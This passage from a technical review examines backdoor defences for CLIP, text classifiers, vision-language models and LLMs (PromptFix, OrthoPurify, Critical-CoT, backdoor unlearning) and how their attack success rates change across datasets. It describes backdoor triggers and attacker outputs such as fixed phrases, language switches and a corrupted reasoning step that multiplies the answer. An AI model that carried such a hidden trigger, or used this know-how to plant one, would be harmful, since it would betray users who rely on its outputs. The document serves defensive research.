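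With 20,000 ImageNet samples, GARD brought the ASR below 1% for six attacks on each of two CLIP encoders. The penalty for patches was critical against BadCLIP, and the penalty for whole-picture changes was critical against BadVision, as the first comparison would suggest. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and ASR on ImageNet and did not use RVPT as a baseline. Testing GARD and RVPT on ImageNet-A, after applying each to the same poisoned model, would show whether a defence can make CLIP's features resist triggers without losing so much accuracy on unfamiliar pictures.

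## Language models and multimodal generators under a change of corpus

For a language model, a change of domain means a change of corpus, such as from product reviews to film reviews. *PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang of *Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*) reports an early test of a backdoor defence under such a change. Like the prompt defences for CLIP, its method leaves the backdoored model's weights unchanged and learns a few input vectors. It works on text classifiers and needs only a handful of clean examples.

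### Soft triggers and fixing tokens

Earlier defences for text classifiers usually reconstruct the trigger, then fine-tune the model to ignore it. DBS (dynamic bound-scaling), a 2022 method that serves as PromptFix's baseline, works this way. Let $h_\theta$ be the classifier, $t$ the target class and $x\oplus s$ the text $x$ with a candidate trigger $s$ inserted. The two stages are

$$\hat s = \arg\min_s \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x\oplus s),\, t)\big], \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_{\theta'}(x\oplus \hat s),\, y) + \ell(h_{\theta'}(x),\, y)\big]$$

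The fine-tuning can only be as good as the reconstructed trigger, and words are hard to reconstruct because a search can't move gradually from one word to the next. For a model whose trigger was the word "tale", DBS returned a list that included "necklace", "spin" and "securities". The defender also has to guess where the trigger belongs, since some backdoors respond only when it is in a particular half of the text.

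PromptFix doesn't try to name the trigger. It uses soft tokens, which are input vectors that need not match any real word. One set, $s$, imitates the trigger, and each of its tokens is a weighted average of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary. The other set, $P$, is the fixing prompt, which stays in front of the input after the defence is finished. PromptFix trains the two sets against each other:

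$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, w\,\ell\big(h_\theta([P;x]),\, y\big) \;-\; \min_s \ell\big(h_\theta([P;s;x]),\, t\big)\Big]$$

The semicolons denote concatenation. The inner step searches for the soft trigger that best produces the target class despite the current prompt. The outer step changes the prompt to counteract that trigger, while the term weighted by $w$ keeps the model accurate on ordinary text. PromptFix alternates between the two steps for 25 rounds, so later searches can find what remains of the backdoor after the prompt has suppressed the most obvious part. In practice, the outer step trains the model to label triggered text correctly, which is stricter than only avoiding the target class.

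A prompt tuned on two or four examples can easily overfit. To limit this, PromptFix penalises any change that the prompt makes to the model's representation of clean text:

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \big\|\phi([P;x]) - \phi(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector that the language model passes to its classification layer. One version of PromptFix also puts a threshold on the loss for triggered text:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \ell\big(h_\theta([P;s;x]),\, y\big) - \ell\big(h_\theta(x),\, y\big) + c\Big)$$

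With $c=-0.1$, this term is zero once the loss on triggered text is within 0.1 of the original model's loss on the same text without trigger or prompt. The outer step then stops working on that example, while the inner search keeps looking for other traces of the backdoor.

Both safeguards compare the repaired model with the backdoored one on clean text, so the defender doesn't need a clean model. To find the target class, PromptFix runs once for each class and picks the class where it finds the strongest and most stable backdoor.

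### From product reviews to film reviews

The main test used 100 backdoored classifiers from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. Each classifier used DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The organisers had trained and poisoned the classifiers on Amazon product reviews. Zhang and colleagues purified them with clean Amazon reviews in the main test and with IMDB film reviews in a second test. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

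| Clean examples | DBS, Amazon | PromptFix, Amazon | DBS, IMDB | PromptFix, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.08% / 12.33% | 75.92% / 15.93% | 67.14% / 18.82% | 72.84% / 16.73% |
| 4 | 71.22% / 10.60% | 75.19% / 10.56% | 71.49% / 11.99% | 73.64% / 10.89% |
| 8 | not reported | not reported | 79.63% / 8.37% | 77.86% / 4.86% |

On IMDB, PromptFix had a lower ASR than DBS at every tuning-set size. It was also more accurate with two or four examples, but DBS was 1.77 points more accurate with eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DBS tuning far more parameters, which lets it adapt better to the new corpus when it has enough data. The penalty $L_{\text{rep}}$ may add to the difference, because it ties how the model represents film reviews to what it learnt from product reviews.

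The design differs from the ImageNet tests, in which the defender tunes on photographs and then applies the model to other kinds of picture. Here the purification data and the test data apparently both come from IMDB, although the paper only implies this for the test data. The poisoned training data come from elsewhere:

$$p_{\text{training}} \neq p_{\text{purification}} = p_{\text{use}}$$

This is strictly a matched test, because the tuning and test data come from the same corpus, although that corpus is new to the model. It therefore shows whether someone who adapts a poisoned model to a new corpus can remove the backdoor with a few examples from that corpus. It doesn't show whether a prompt tuned on film reviews would protect the model on other kinds of text.

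The change of corpus seems to have done little harm to PromptFix, whose ASR was less than one point higher on IMDB than on Amazon reviews. For DBS with two examples, the ASR was 6.49 points higher. These comparisons are rough because each method's learning rate differed between the two tests. The IMDB results also lack a row for the undefended model. On Amazon reviews, that model had an accuracy of 88.4% and an ASR of 91.06%, but these figures may not hold for film reviews.

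The ASR is also hard to interpret when there are only two classes. After PromptFix with eight examples, the model misclassified 22.14% of clean film reviews. If it made mistakes equally often in both classes and the trigger had no effect, about 22% of triggered reviews would end up in the target class, but only 4.86% did. Either the prompt makes the model less likely to predict the target class when the trigger is present, or the model has become less likely to predict that class for any review. In the second case, if the classes are equally common, it would misclassify about 39% of genuine target-class reviews. Accuracy for each class would show which explanation is correct.

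The IMDB test also used fairly simple triggers (characters, words and phrases). In a separate test on SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, PromptFix left an ASR of 55.92% for an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure. It left 72.13% for SOS, an attack that teaches the model to ignore incomplete triggers and so defeats a search that works piece by piece. The IMDB results don't show how well PromptFix would perform against these two attacks under a change of corpus.

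### Measuring attacks on generated text

A generator has no fixed list of classes, so researchers need a rule that decides whether an output shows the attacker's behaviour. If $G$ is the generator and $m$ is a rule that returns 1 for such an output and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x\in T : m(G(x\oplus\delta))=1\}|}{|T|}$$

The simplest way to decide whether an attack succeeded is to search the output for a fixed string. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the output contains "you have been hacked lol", ignoring case. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "banana". The long phrase almost never appears by accident, but the search would miss an output that contained only part of it. "Banana"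 can appear in a correct caption, and an undefended model had an attack success rate of 0.3% on pictures without a trigger.

Other behaviours take more judgement to score. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, study backdoors that switch the output to French or German, make it positive or negative, or change it to capitals or lower case. They detect language and sentiment with separate classifiers. Ordinary English text is often positive but never in French, so an ASR of 20% would mean something different for those two backdoors. Scoring outputs produced without the trigger in the same way would give a baseline for each.

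In *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026), the attacker corrupts a model's step-by-step reasoning so that, when the trigger appears, the model adds a step that multiplies the correct answer by some number. Truong and Le report one ASR for outputs that contain the malicious step and another for final answers that match the attacker's. A second language model does much of the marking, so some results also depend on how well it follows its criteria.

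Clean accuracy still works for arithmetic and for short answers to questions about pictures. For captions, researchers use scores such as BLEU@4, which counts word sequences shared with captions written by people, and CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases. CIDEr is not a percentage and often exceeds 100, and it also depends on style. Yang and colleagues found that on COCO, the clean vision–language model LLaVA-1.5 scored 125.23 and clean Qwen3-VL scored 67.61. They attribute the gap to Qwen3-VL's longer captions. A defence that changes caption length can therefore lower CIDEr without making the captions less accurate, which matters when the purification data come from a collection with its own caption style.

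### One arithmetic dataset for training, another for testing

Critical-CoT teaches a model to notice triggers and ignore them. The defender inserts about 50 invented triggers into ordinary problems. An auxiliary model then writes responses that point out the trigger, disregard it and solve the problem correctly. The defended model learns to imitate these responses, then trains on pairs of good and bad responses, which makes it better at telling triggered problems from clean ones and less prone to false alarms.

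Truong and Le trained the defence on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, then did the reverse. The table compares these results with those for training and testing on the same dataset.

| Model | Tested on | Triggers detected, same dataset | Triggers detected, other dataset | Accuracy under attack, same dataset | Accuracy under attack, other dataset |
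|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 98.9% | 94.8% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH | 92.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | GSM8K | 94.9% | 94.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | MATH | 96.9% | 95.8% | 38.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 93.9% | 98.6% | 95.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH | 96.8% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 98.8% |

This is a cross-domain test because the defender tunes the model on one dataset and applies it to another with the same kind of task. Trigger detection fell in five of the six cases, but never by more than 4.1 points. Accuracy under attack rose in some cases and fell in others, and the largest fall was 8.6 points, for Qwen3 on GSM8K.

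The cross-domain results don't include ASR. Detection results can't replace it because, as Truong and Le point out, a model may identify a trigger and still give the attacker's answer. Accuracy under attack does set an upper limit on ASR, since a correct answer can't also be the attacker's unless the attacker's multiplication leaves it unchanged, as with zero. The ASR for final answers was therefore at most about 7% for GPT-OSS and 13% for Qwen3. The limit for LLaMA-2, about 65%, is not very informative because the model also gets most clean problems wrong. When training and test data came from the same dataset, the measured ASR for this kind of attack never exceeded 0.22%.

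The cross-domain table also reports how often the model noticed a malicious step in the worked examples supplied with the question. Such examples exist only in in-context attacks, where the attacker puts poisoned examples in the prompt and the weights contain no backdoor. The test therefore shows that the model's ability to notice malicious steps carries over to new problems, but it doesn't show that purification does. For backdoors in the weights, Critical-CoT left an ASR below 1% on matched data, but the paper has no cross-domain results.

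Truong and Le state that the defender's invented triggers used in testing, "@_@" and "In arcane parlance", were absent from the training set, but their description of that set gives both as examples of the triggers it contains. If the model had seen them in training, the results would show transfer to new problems but not to new triggers.

False alarms could also increase on a new corpus, because unfamiliar wording may look like a trigger. A variant of Critical-CoT that uses instructions instead of training flagged the harmless phrase "For Christmas". The trained version flagged about 1% of clean inputs in matched tests, but the cross-domain table doesn't give this rate.

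Another test also changed the task. The defence was trained on arithmetic and tested on multiple-choice questions, or the reverse. In the multiple-choice questions, the backdoor moves the answer to the next letter. The models still detected between 89.9% and 96.6% of the malicious steps, again with no ASR.

### Captions for COCO and Flickr30k

Fang and colleagues defend multimodal models during training, so their method prevents a backdoor instead of purifying a finished model. The defender trains on a dataset called LADD without knowing that 5% of it is poisoned. For each picture, the method makes a copy in which a region covering 1% to 5% of the area is hidden, shuffled or filled with noise. A poisoned picture tends to produce the same fixed output in both versions, while the wording for an ordinary picture varies slightly. The training loss therefore penalises similarity between the two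 outputs:

$$L_{\text{def}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|^2 + \lambda_2\, \text{sim}(q,\tilde q) + \lambda_3 \max(0,\, H_0 - H)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the altered copy, $\phi$ gives the model's internal features, and $q$ and $\tilde q$ are the next-word probabilities for the original and the altered copy. The second term keeps the features of the two versions close, so a small patch affects them less. $H$ is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is sure of one word, and the last term stops it from falling below $H_0$.

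The tests used COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. For the OpenFlamingo model, the ASRs were:

| Attack | COCO, no defence | COCO, defended | Flickr30k, no defence | Flickr30k, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.9% | 48.7% | 98.2% | 53.0% |
| Blended | 98.5% | 58.6% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Low-frequency | 98.9% | 38.7% | 97.1% | 42.6% |
| WaNet | 96.7% | 45.8% | 95.4% | 48.4% |
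| Input-aware | 98.1% | 27.1% | 98.1% | 32.3% |
| DualKey | 98.9% | 30.7% | 98.6% | 35.8% |

With the defence, the ASR was higher on Flickr30k than on COCO for all six attacks, by 2.2 to 5.2 points. Without it, the average ASR was slightly lower on Flickr30k, so the defence seems a little less effective there. It's less clear that a shift from the training data is the cause, because Fang and colleagues don't describe LADD's pictures or show which test set resembles them more. The larger problem is that between a quarter and three fifths of attack attempts still succeed on either dataset with the defence.

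It also makes captions somewhat worse. On pictures without a trigger, CIDEr fell by about the same amount on both datasets, from 98.9 to 89.4 on COCO and from 86.6 to 78.5 on Flickr30k.

### Removing hijacked directions with foreign data

OrthoPurify, a method by Yang and colleagues, purifies a finished model without further training. It applies to vision–language models in which an adapter translates image features into a form the language model can use. The attacker poisons the adapter's fine-tuning data. The original adapter weights $W_0$ are public, so the defender can subtract them from the suspect weights $W_{\text{bd}}$ to get the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made.

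A standard matrix decomposition picks out the $k$ input directions in which this change is strongest. To learn which of them belong to the ordinary task, the defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original adapter for a few steps on clean examples and extracts its $k$ strongest directions too. If the columns of $V_{\text{bd}}$ and $V_{\text{ref}}$ hold the two sets of directions, the angles $\theta_i$ between the sets come from

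$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{ref}} = A\,\text{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_k)\,B^\top$$

where $A$ and $B$ are rotations. For LLaVA-1.5, most angles were below 30°, but one exceeded 70° in each of six attacks. Yang and colleagues call such directions "hijacked", because fine-tuning has used them for the backdoor instead of the task. OrthoPurify collects every direction with an angle above 50° in a matrix $D$ and removes that part of the change:

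$$W_{\text{pure}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

With 64 clean examples, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0% for all six attacks on two models and two tasks. After plain fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, the ASR for BadNets on LLaVA-1.5 was still 98.44%.

A test of mismatched clean data varied the source of the clean examples while keeping the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 and the COCO test pictures fixed. TrojVLM, the second attack in the table, inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

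| Clean examples | CIDEr, BadNets | CIDEr, TrojVLM | ASR, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 121.48 | 107.66 | 99.41% and 100% |
| COCO | 125.85 | 130.08 | 0% |
| Flickr30k | 111.80 | 122.37 | 0% |
| COCO with shortened captions | 112.03 | 121.21 | 0% |
| VQAv2 (questions about pictures) | 119.29 | 108.63 | 0% |

This design purifies the model with data from another source, as Wei and colleagues did for image classifiers, and the results follow the same pattern. The change of source reduced the quality of ordinary outputs but didn't bring the backdoor back. The attack succeeded on none of the 512 test pictures, which is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 0.6%.

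Caption style may account for much of the lost quality. Shortening COCO's captions from an average of 10.3 words to 4.3, with the pictures unchanged, reduced quality as much as switching to Flickr30k did. Style can't be the whole explanation, since VQAv2's answers of one to three words did less harm in the BadNets case.

The method's use of clean data may explain why its errors reduce quality. Examples from another domain represent the ordinary task less accurately, so some useful directions may look unfamiliar and exceed the 50° limit. OrthoPurify would then remove them along with the backdoor. The backdoor direction would survive only if the foreign data happened to produce a similar one, which is unlikely for a random patch. Counting the directions removed with each source of clean data would test this explanation.

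Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the method by training a BadNets backdoor with a penalty that kept its directions close to those of the ordinary task. At the usual limit of 50°, more than 91% of attacks still worked over a wide range of penalties. Lowering the limit to 20° brought the ASR to 0% with little loss of quality, but that experiment did not use foreign clean examples. With foreign examples, a 20° limit could remove many more useful directions. Both attacks in the mismatch test use patches, so blends and warps remain untested with foreign data.

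### A new trigger in the same corpus

All of these tests change the data. Whether a defence works against a trigger that differs from the one it trained against is a separate problem. If $\text{ASR}(D,\delta)$ is the attack success rate on corpus $D$ with trigger $\delta$, then tests of a change of corpus compare $\text{ASR}(D_A,\delta)$ with $\text{ASR}(D_B,\delta)$, while tests of a change of trigger compare $\text{ASR}(D,\delta_1)$ with $\text{ASR}(D,\delta_2)$.

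Bouger and colleagues changed only the trigger between tuning and testing, and kept the corpus the same. They tested six language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for switching to French. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text from FineWeb-Edu. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the original continuation unchanged, so the model learnt to ignore the trigger. They then measured all of the model's backdoors on other FineWeb-Edu samples.

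Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did training against either of the triggers that change capitalisation. A control run on the same corpus without any triggers had no such effect, so simple forgetting doesn't explain the result. The effect also occurred between backdoors added at different stages of training. In Gaperon, removing a backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added to force lower case weakened the French and German backdoors that the model's developers had planted earlier, during pre-training.

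Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were much harder to remove. The backdoor that makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" kept an ASR close to 100% when the training targeted other kinds of behaviour. The captioning experiments use the same type of target, "you have been hacked lol".

To explain the pattern, the team measured how much each removal changes every component of the model. Let $\bar d_i^{(l)}$ be the average change in the activations of component $l$ after removal $i$, measured on text with the trigger of the backdoor under test. The distance between two removals is

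$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_l \big|\bar d_i^{(l)} - \bar d_j^{(l)}\big|$$

Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the changes it made to the model were close to those made by removing the second backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the second backdoor's remaining attack success rate was 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.721 for the larger Gaperon model. The distance accounts for how much each component changes but not the direction of the change, so two removals can be a small distance apart and still differ. A defender can't compute it for an unknown backdoor because the calculation requires that backdoor's trigger.

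Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's backdoor too. They acknowledge that their triggers all have the same form, so the models may have learnt to ignore any odd sequence of three words. A backdoor triggered by ordinary words or a sentence structure might survive. The proposal also depends on protection learnt on educational web pages holding in conversations, program code or other text, which they didn't test. To separate the two risks, researchers could remove one backdoor on web text, then test both its trigger and an untouched one on web text and on a second corpus. If the removed trigger worked again on the second corpus, the cause would be the change of corpus. If only the untouched trigger worked there, the protection would have failed to carry over when the trigger and the corpus both changed.

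## What the attack success rates do and do not show

The same attack can be stronger on some images than on others, so a defence can work equally well on a new domain even if the attack success rate (ASR) is higher there, or work less well even if the ASR is similar.

### The residual ratio

Researchers can allow for the strength of the attack by dividing the ASR after the defence by the ASR without it, using the same test set $D$ for both:

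$$\rho(D) = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{defended}}(D)}{\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}(D)}$$

This residual ratio is 0 if the defence stops every attack and 1 if it makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the visual prompts called RVPT, report both rates for all four ImageNet variants. For CleanCLIP against BadNets, their figures give these ratios:

| Test set | ASR, no defence | ASR, CleanCLIP | Residual ratio | ASR if the ratio had stayed at 29% |
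|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.69% | 23.79% | 29% | 23.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 86.55% | 31.38% | 36% | 24.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 92.11% | 26.54% | 29% | 26.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 66.63% | 32.99% | 50% | 19.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 92.97% | 59.11% | 64% | 26.7% |

After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 2.75 points higher on sketches than on ImageNet, but it was the same fraction of the undefended ASR, so the stronger attack on sketches accounts for the whole rise. On ImageNet-R, the ASR after CleanCLIP was 9.2 points higher than on ImageNet, even though the undefended ASR was 16 points lower. The defence therefore lost more of its effect on ImageNet-R than the 9.2-point rise alone indicates.

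The raw ASR can be lower on the dataset where the defence works less well. After CleanCLIP, the ASR for WaNet was 11.10% on ImageNet and 9.35% on Caltech101. Without the defence, it was 87.18% on ImageNet and 63.21% on Caltech101. CleanCLIP therefore left 12.7% of the original ASR on ImageNet and 14.8% on Caltech101.

The ratio is not exactly the share of successful attacks that survive the defence. If $S_0$ means that the attack succeeds on a picture without the defence and $S_1$ that it succeeds with it, then

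$$\rho = P(S_1 \mid S_0) + \frac{P(S_1 \text{ and not } S_0)}{P(S_0)}$$

The second term covers pictures on which the attack works only after purification. It is probably small on ImageNet but could matter on a domain where tuning has damaged the model. Subtracting an unpoisoned model's ASR from both rates would correct for ordinary mistakes that happen to match the target class, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that ASR.

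### How well triggers carry over without a defence

Some attacks work almost perfectly on data that the attacker never used. Bai and colleagues trained trigger-aware BadCLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets, keeping the ImageNet target class among the possible answers. The attack success rate was 100% on nine datasets and 99.77% on the tenth, a texture dataset. It was between 99.70% and 100% on four variants of ImageNet.

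The attack's success on classes not used for training seems to depend on a prompt that changes with each image. When Bai and colleagues trained a version with a fixed prompt, the average attack success rate over 11 datasets was 95.31% on the classes used for training but only 2.21% on the other classes. With image-dependent prompts, the two rates were 99.52% and 99.02%.

*CLIP-Inspector* extends this kind of test to three more attacks: Blended, WaNet and SIBA, which uses a sparse and nearly invisible trigger. Averaged over ten datasets and all four attacks, the ASR was 89.4% on the classes used for tuning and 82.0% on the rest, but the results varied widely. On the ImageNet classes not used for tuning, the mean was 75.31% and the standard deviation 41.10 points, which would fit three attacks that succeeded about 96% of the time and one that succeeded about 14% of the time.

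An attack's success can also depend on where the attacker's data come from. Bai and colleagues compared their method with BadEncoder, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on extra pictures. BadEncoder's ASR on STL10, a set of pictures of everyday objects, was 92.47% with 5,000 extra pictures from STL10 but 11.45% with 5,000 from SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers.

*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2024) shows a similar weakness in models that write text about images. The attacker poisoned 5% of a training set whose images differed in style from the original data. The ASR of almost all the attacks fell, and it fell more than the quality of ordinary captions did. The generalisation score of an attack with a low-frequency trigger was 0.73 with Expressionist images and 0.01 with Realist ones. Another attack's score stayed at about 0.99.

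After the shift to Realist images, the ASR for that low-frequency trigger could be close to zero even without a defence, so a low ASR would not show that a defence worked. With trigger-aware BadCLIP, the undefended ASR stays near 100%, so the residual ratio is almost the same as the defended ASR.

### Ceilings and floors

A small rise in attack success rate (ASR) on a new domain doesn't show that a defence is robust if the rate was already close to 100%. Against BadCLIP on ImageNet, Kong and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.68% after plain fine-tuning and 94.44% after CleanCLIP, so these rates can rise by at most 4.32 and 5.56 points.

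The same limit may affect the rises in attack success rate that Kong and colleagues report on ImageNet-V2 for an unnamed attack. If the attack was BadCLIP, the 3.31-point rise for plain fine-tuning was 77% of the largest rise possible, and the attack then succeeded on about 99% of pictures.

Very low rates have the opposite problem, because a defence can weaken considerably before its ASR rises by even one point. The earlier illustration with margins offers a way to compare defences at different levels. In that model, $\text{ASR}=\Phi(u-\mu)$, where $u$ is the trigger's push, $\mu$ is the mean clean margin and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The change between domains A and B is then

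$$s = \Phi^{-1}(\text{ASR}_B) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{ASR}_A)$$

This is how much the push has increased relative to the margin, in standard deviations of the margin. The table shows the values for the move from ImageNet to ImageNet-A, calculated from the rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Attack and defence | ASR, ImageNet | ASR, ImageNet-A | Rise in points | Residual ratio, ImageNet-A | $s$ |
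|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CleanCLIP | 23.79% | 59.11% | 35.32 | 64% | 0.94 |
| BadNets, RVPT | 0.05% | 1.64% | 1.59 | 1.8% | 1.16 |
| BadCLIP, CleanCLIP | 89.70% | 98.18% | 8.48 | 98% | 0.83 |
| BadCLIP, RVPT | 2.76% | 12.84% | 10.08 | 13% | 0.78 |

For BadNets, the change of domain raised CleanCLIP's ASR by far more points than RVPT's, but RVPT weakened slightly more on the $s$ scale. RVPT's ASR started so low that the attack still rarely succeeded. For BadCLIP, CleanCLIP's ASR rose by fewer points than RVPT's only because CleanCLIP already gave little protection.

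The $s$ scale relies on a crude model and shouldn't replace the other figures. It also includes changes in the attack. For BadNets, the undefended model has an $s$ of 0.53, more than half of CleanCLIP's. Researchers should report the ASR on both domains, the difference and the residual ratio together, because each can mislead alone.

A score that measures only consistency is particularly risky. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, propose a Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For $E$ experiments on a set of datasets $\mathcal{D}$, it is

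$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{D\in\mathcal{D}} \big|\text{ASR}_e(D) - \mu_e\big|$$

where $\mu_e$ is the mean ASR in experiment $e$ over all the datasets. A low score means that the ASR changes little from one dataset to another. Applied to BadCLIP on ImageNet and its four variants, the formula gives 3.44 points for RVPT, 3.36 for CleanCLIP and 0.07 for no defence at all. The undefended model has the best score because the attack nearly always succeeds.

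Abad and colleagues found a related problem with the three defences whose scores were closest to zero. On ImageNet, Trap and Replace and I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, and PDB failed completely.

### Wrong answers that the ASR leaves out

The ASR doesn't count triggered pictures that get a wrong label other than the target class. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many triggered ImageNet pictures each model classified correctly. One of their baselines was a linear probe, which replaces CLIP's text encoder with a new classification layer trained on labelled pictures.

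| Model | BadNets, ASR | BadNets, correct | Blended, ASR | Blended, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.69% | 10.36% | 98.52% | 1.05% |
| CleanCLIP | 23.79% | 39.66% | 0.25% | 46.12% |
| Linear probe | 3.05% | 28.02% | 5.52% | 14.94% |
| RVPT | 0.05% | 58.94% | 0.02% | 53.27% |
| Unpoisoned CLIP | not reported | 58.29% | not reported | 54.16% |

Against BadNets, the linear probe had a much lower ASR than CleanCLIP but classified fewer triggered pictures correctly. Against Blended, the probe gave about 80% of triggered pictures a wrong label other than the target, so an attacker who only wants the model to make mistakes would still succeed most of the time.

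On ImageNet, RVPT had a low ASR and about the same accuracy on triggered pictures as the unpoisoned model, so it restored correct labels rather than replacing one wrong label with another. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on triggered pictures only for ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of this recovery carries over to sketches or to ImageNet-A.

Some of a backdoor's effect can also remain when the ASR is zero. In an image-search test, Zhang and colleagues added one poisoned picture to the collection, searched for the target class, and counted the attack as successful if the picture ranked in the top ten. RVPT reduced the success rate from 74.67% to 0%. But the picture's average position was 82% of the way down the ranking, compared with 96% in a clean model, so the trigger still seems to move the picture up.

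### Unequal comparisons between defences

Zhang and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP on CC3M, so ImageNet was already a new domain for it. The rise in its residual ratio from 29% to 64% therefore doesn't measure the effect of switching from test images in the same domain as its tuning data to images from a different domain.

The linear probe uses labelled pictures from the task, as RVPT does, so it helps separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Against BadNets on ImageNet, it closed 87% of the gap between CleanCLIP's ASR and RVPT's, so much of RVPT's lead there could come from its data. This explanation doesn't work for BadCLIP, where the linear probe left an ASR of 99.70%, or for Blended, where it did worse than CleanCLIP. Zhang and colleagues left the linear probe out of their cross-domain results, although it could have classified all four ImageNet variants.

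In both prompt-tuning papers, the team that designed the new defence also ran CleanCLIP for comparison. Researchers have more reason to find good settings for their own method than for a competitor's. We can partly check for this bias because both teams, as well as Liang and colleagues, who designed BadCLIP, applied CleanCLIP to OpenAI's CLIP after poisoning it with CC3M data. The table gives CleanCLIP's residual ratio on ImageNet in each experiment.

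| Attack | Liang and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 18% | 20% | 29% |
| Blended | 19% | 8% | 0.3% |
| TrojVQA | 45% | 47% | 86% |
| BadCLIP | 91% | 96% | 90% |

The three teams agree that CleanCLIP barely affects BadCLIP, so that finding doesn't depend on one team's settings. Their results for Blended differ widely, with ratios from 0.3% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues' figures give ratios of only 0.3% to 3.2% across ImageNet and its variants, so for this attack the choice of experiment mattered more than the choice of test domain.

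The type of image encoder is one possible reason. Kong and colleagues used a ResNet-50, while Zhang and colleagues used a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, and had to adapt CleanCLIP's settings to it. Changing the encoder also affects RVPT, whose ASR for BadNets on ImageNet was 0.05% with ViT-B/32 and 2.08% with the larger ViT-L/14. That difference is greater than the rise in ASR from ImageNet to ImageNet-A with ViT-B/32.

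Missing error bars make small differences hard to interpret. With RVPT, BadCLIP's ASR was 2.76% on ImageNet and 3.43% on ImageNet-V2. But on ImageNet alone, it rose to 3.72% when Zhang and colleagues dropped "a photo of a" and kept only the class name, and to 3.39% when they left the target class out of the tuning data. These changes are about as large as the difference between the two test sets. The ImageNet-V2 comparison uses the same tuned prompts on both sets, so some of the variation between tuning runs should cancel out, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much.

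Abad and colleagues measured this variation for other defences by repeating a BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. The ASR from a single run may therefore be unreliable even when the clean accuracy is reliable. They recommend reporting the spread over repeated runs and tuning every defence with the same effort. In their own comparison, they used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are.

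### What evaluations usually cover

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and about 20% were tested on the full ImageNet. Most papers used three datasets and one to three types of model. Only 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it.

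The reporting is also incomplete. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report the ASR, while only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Some of the papers study detection, for which other measures are more suitable. But Abad and colleagues also note that many papers omit the ASR without a defence, which readers need to calculate a residual ratio.

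Abad and colleagues object to defences that need clean examples from the model's own training set, because people who download a model seldom have them. They suggest using other examples from the same distribution instead. This is more realistic, but it still assumes that the defender can find such examples, which isn't true of defenders who have only web captions or pictures in another style.

For each paper, the team recorded whether the defender needs clean or additional data. The properties they list don't include whether those data come from the same domain as the test images, so the review can't show how many of the 183 defences have passed a cross-domain test. The team also ran 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Many that worked on the simpler datasets failed on ImageNet. But the team trained a new model for each dataset, so the training, purification and test data all changed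 together, and the results don't show how the defences perform when the purification and test data come from different domains.
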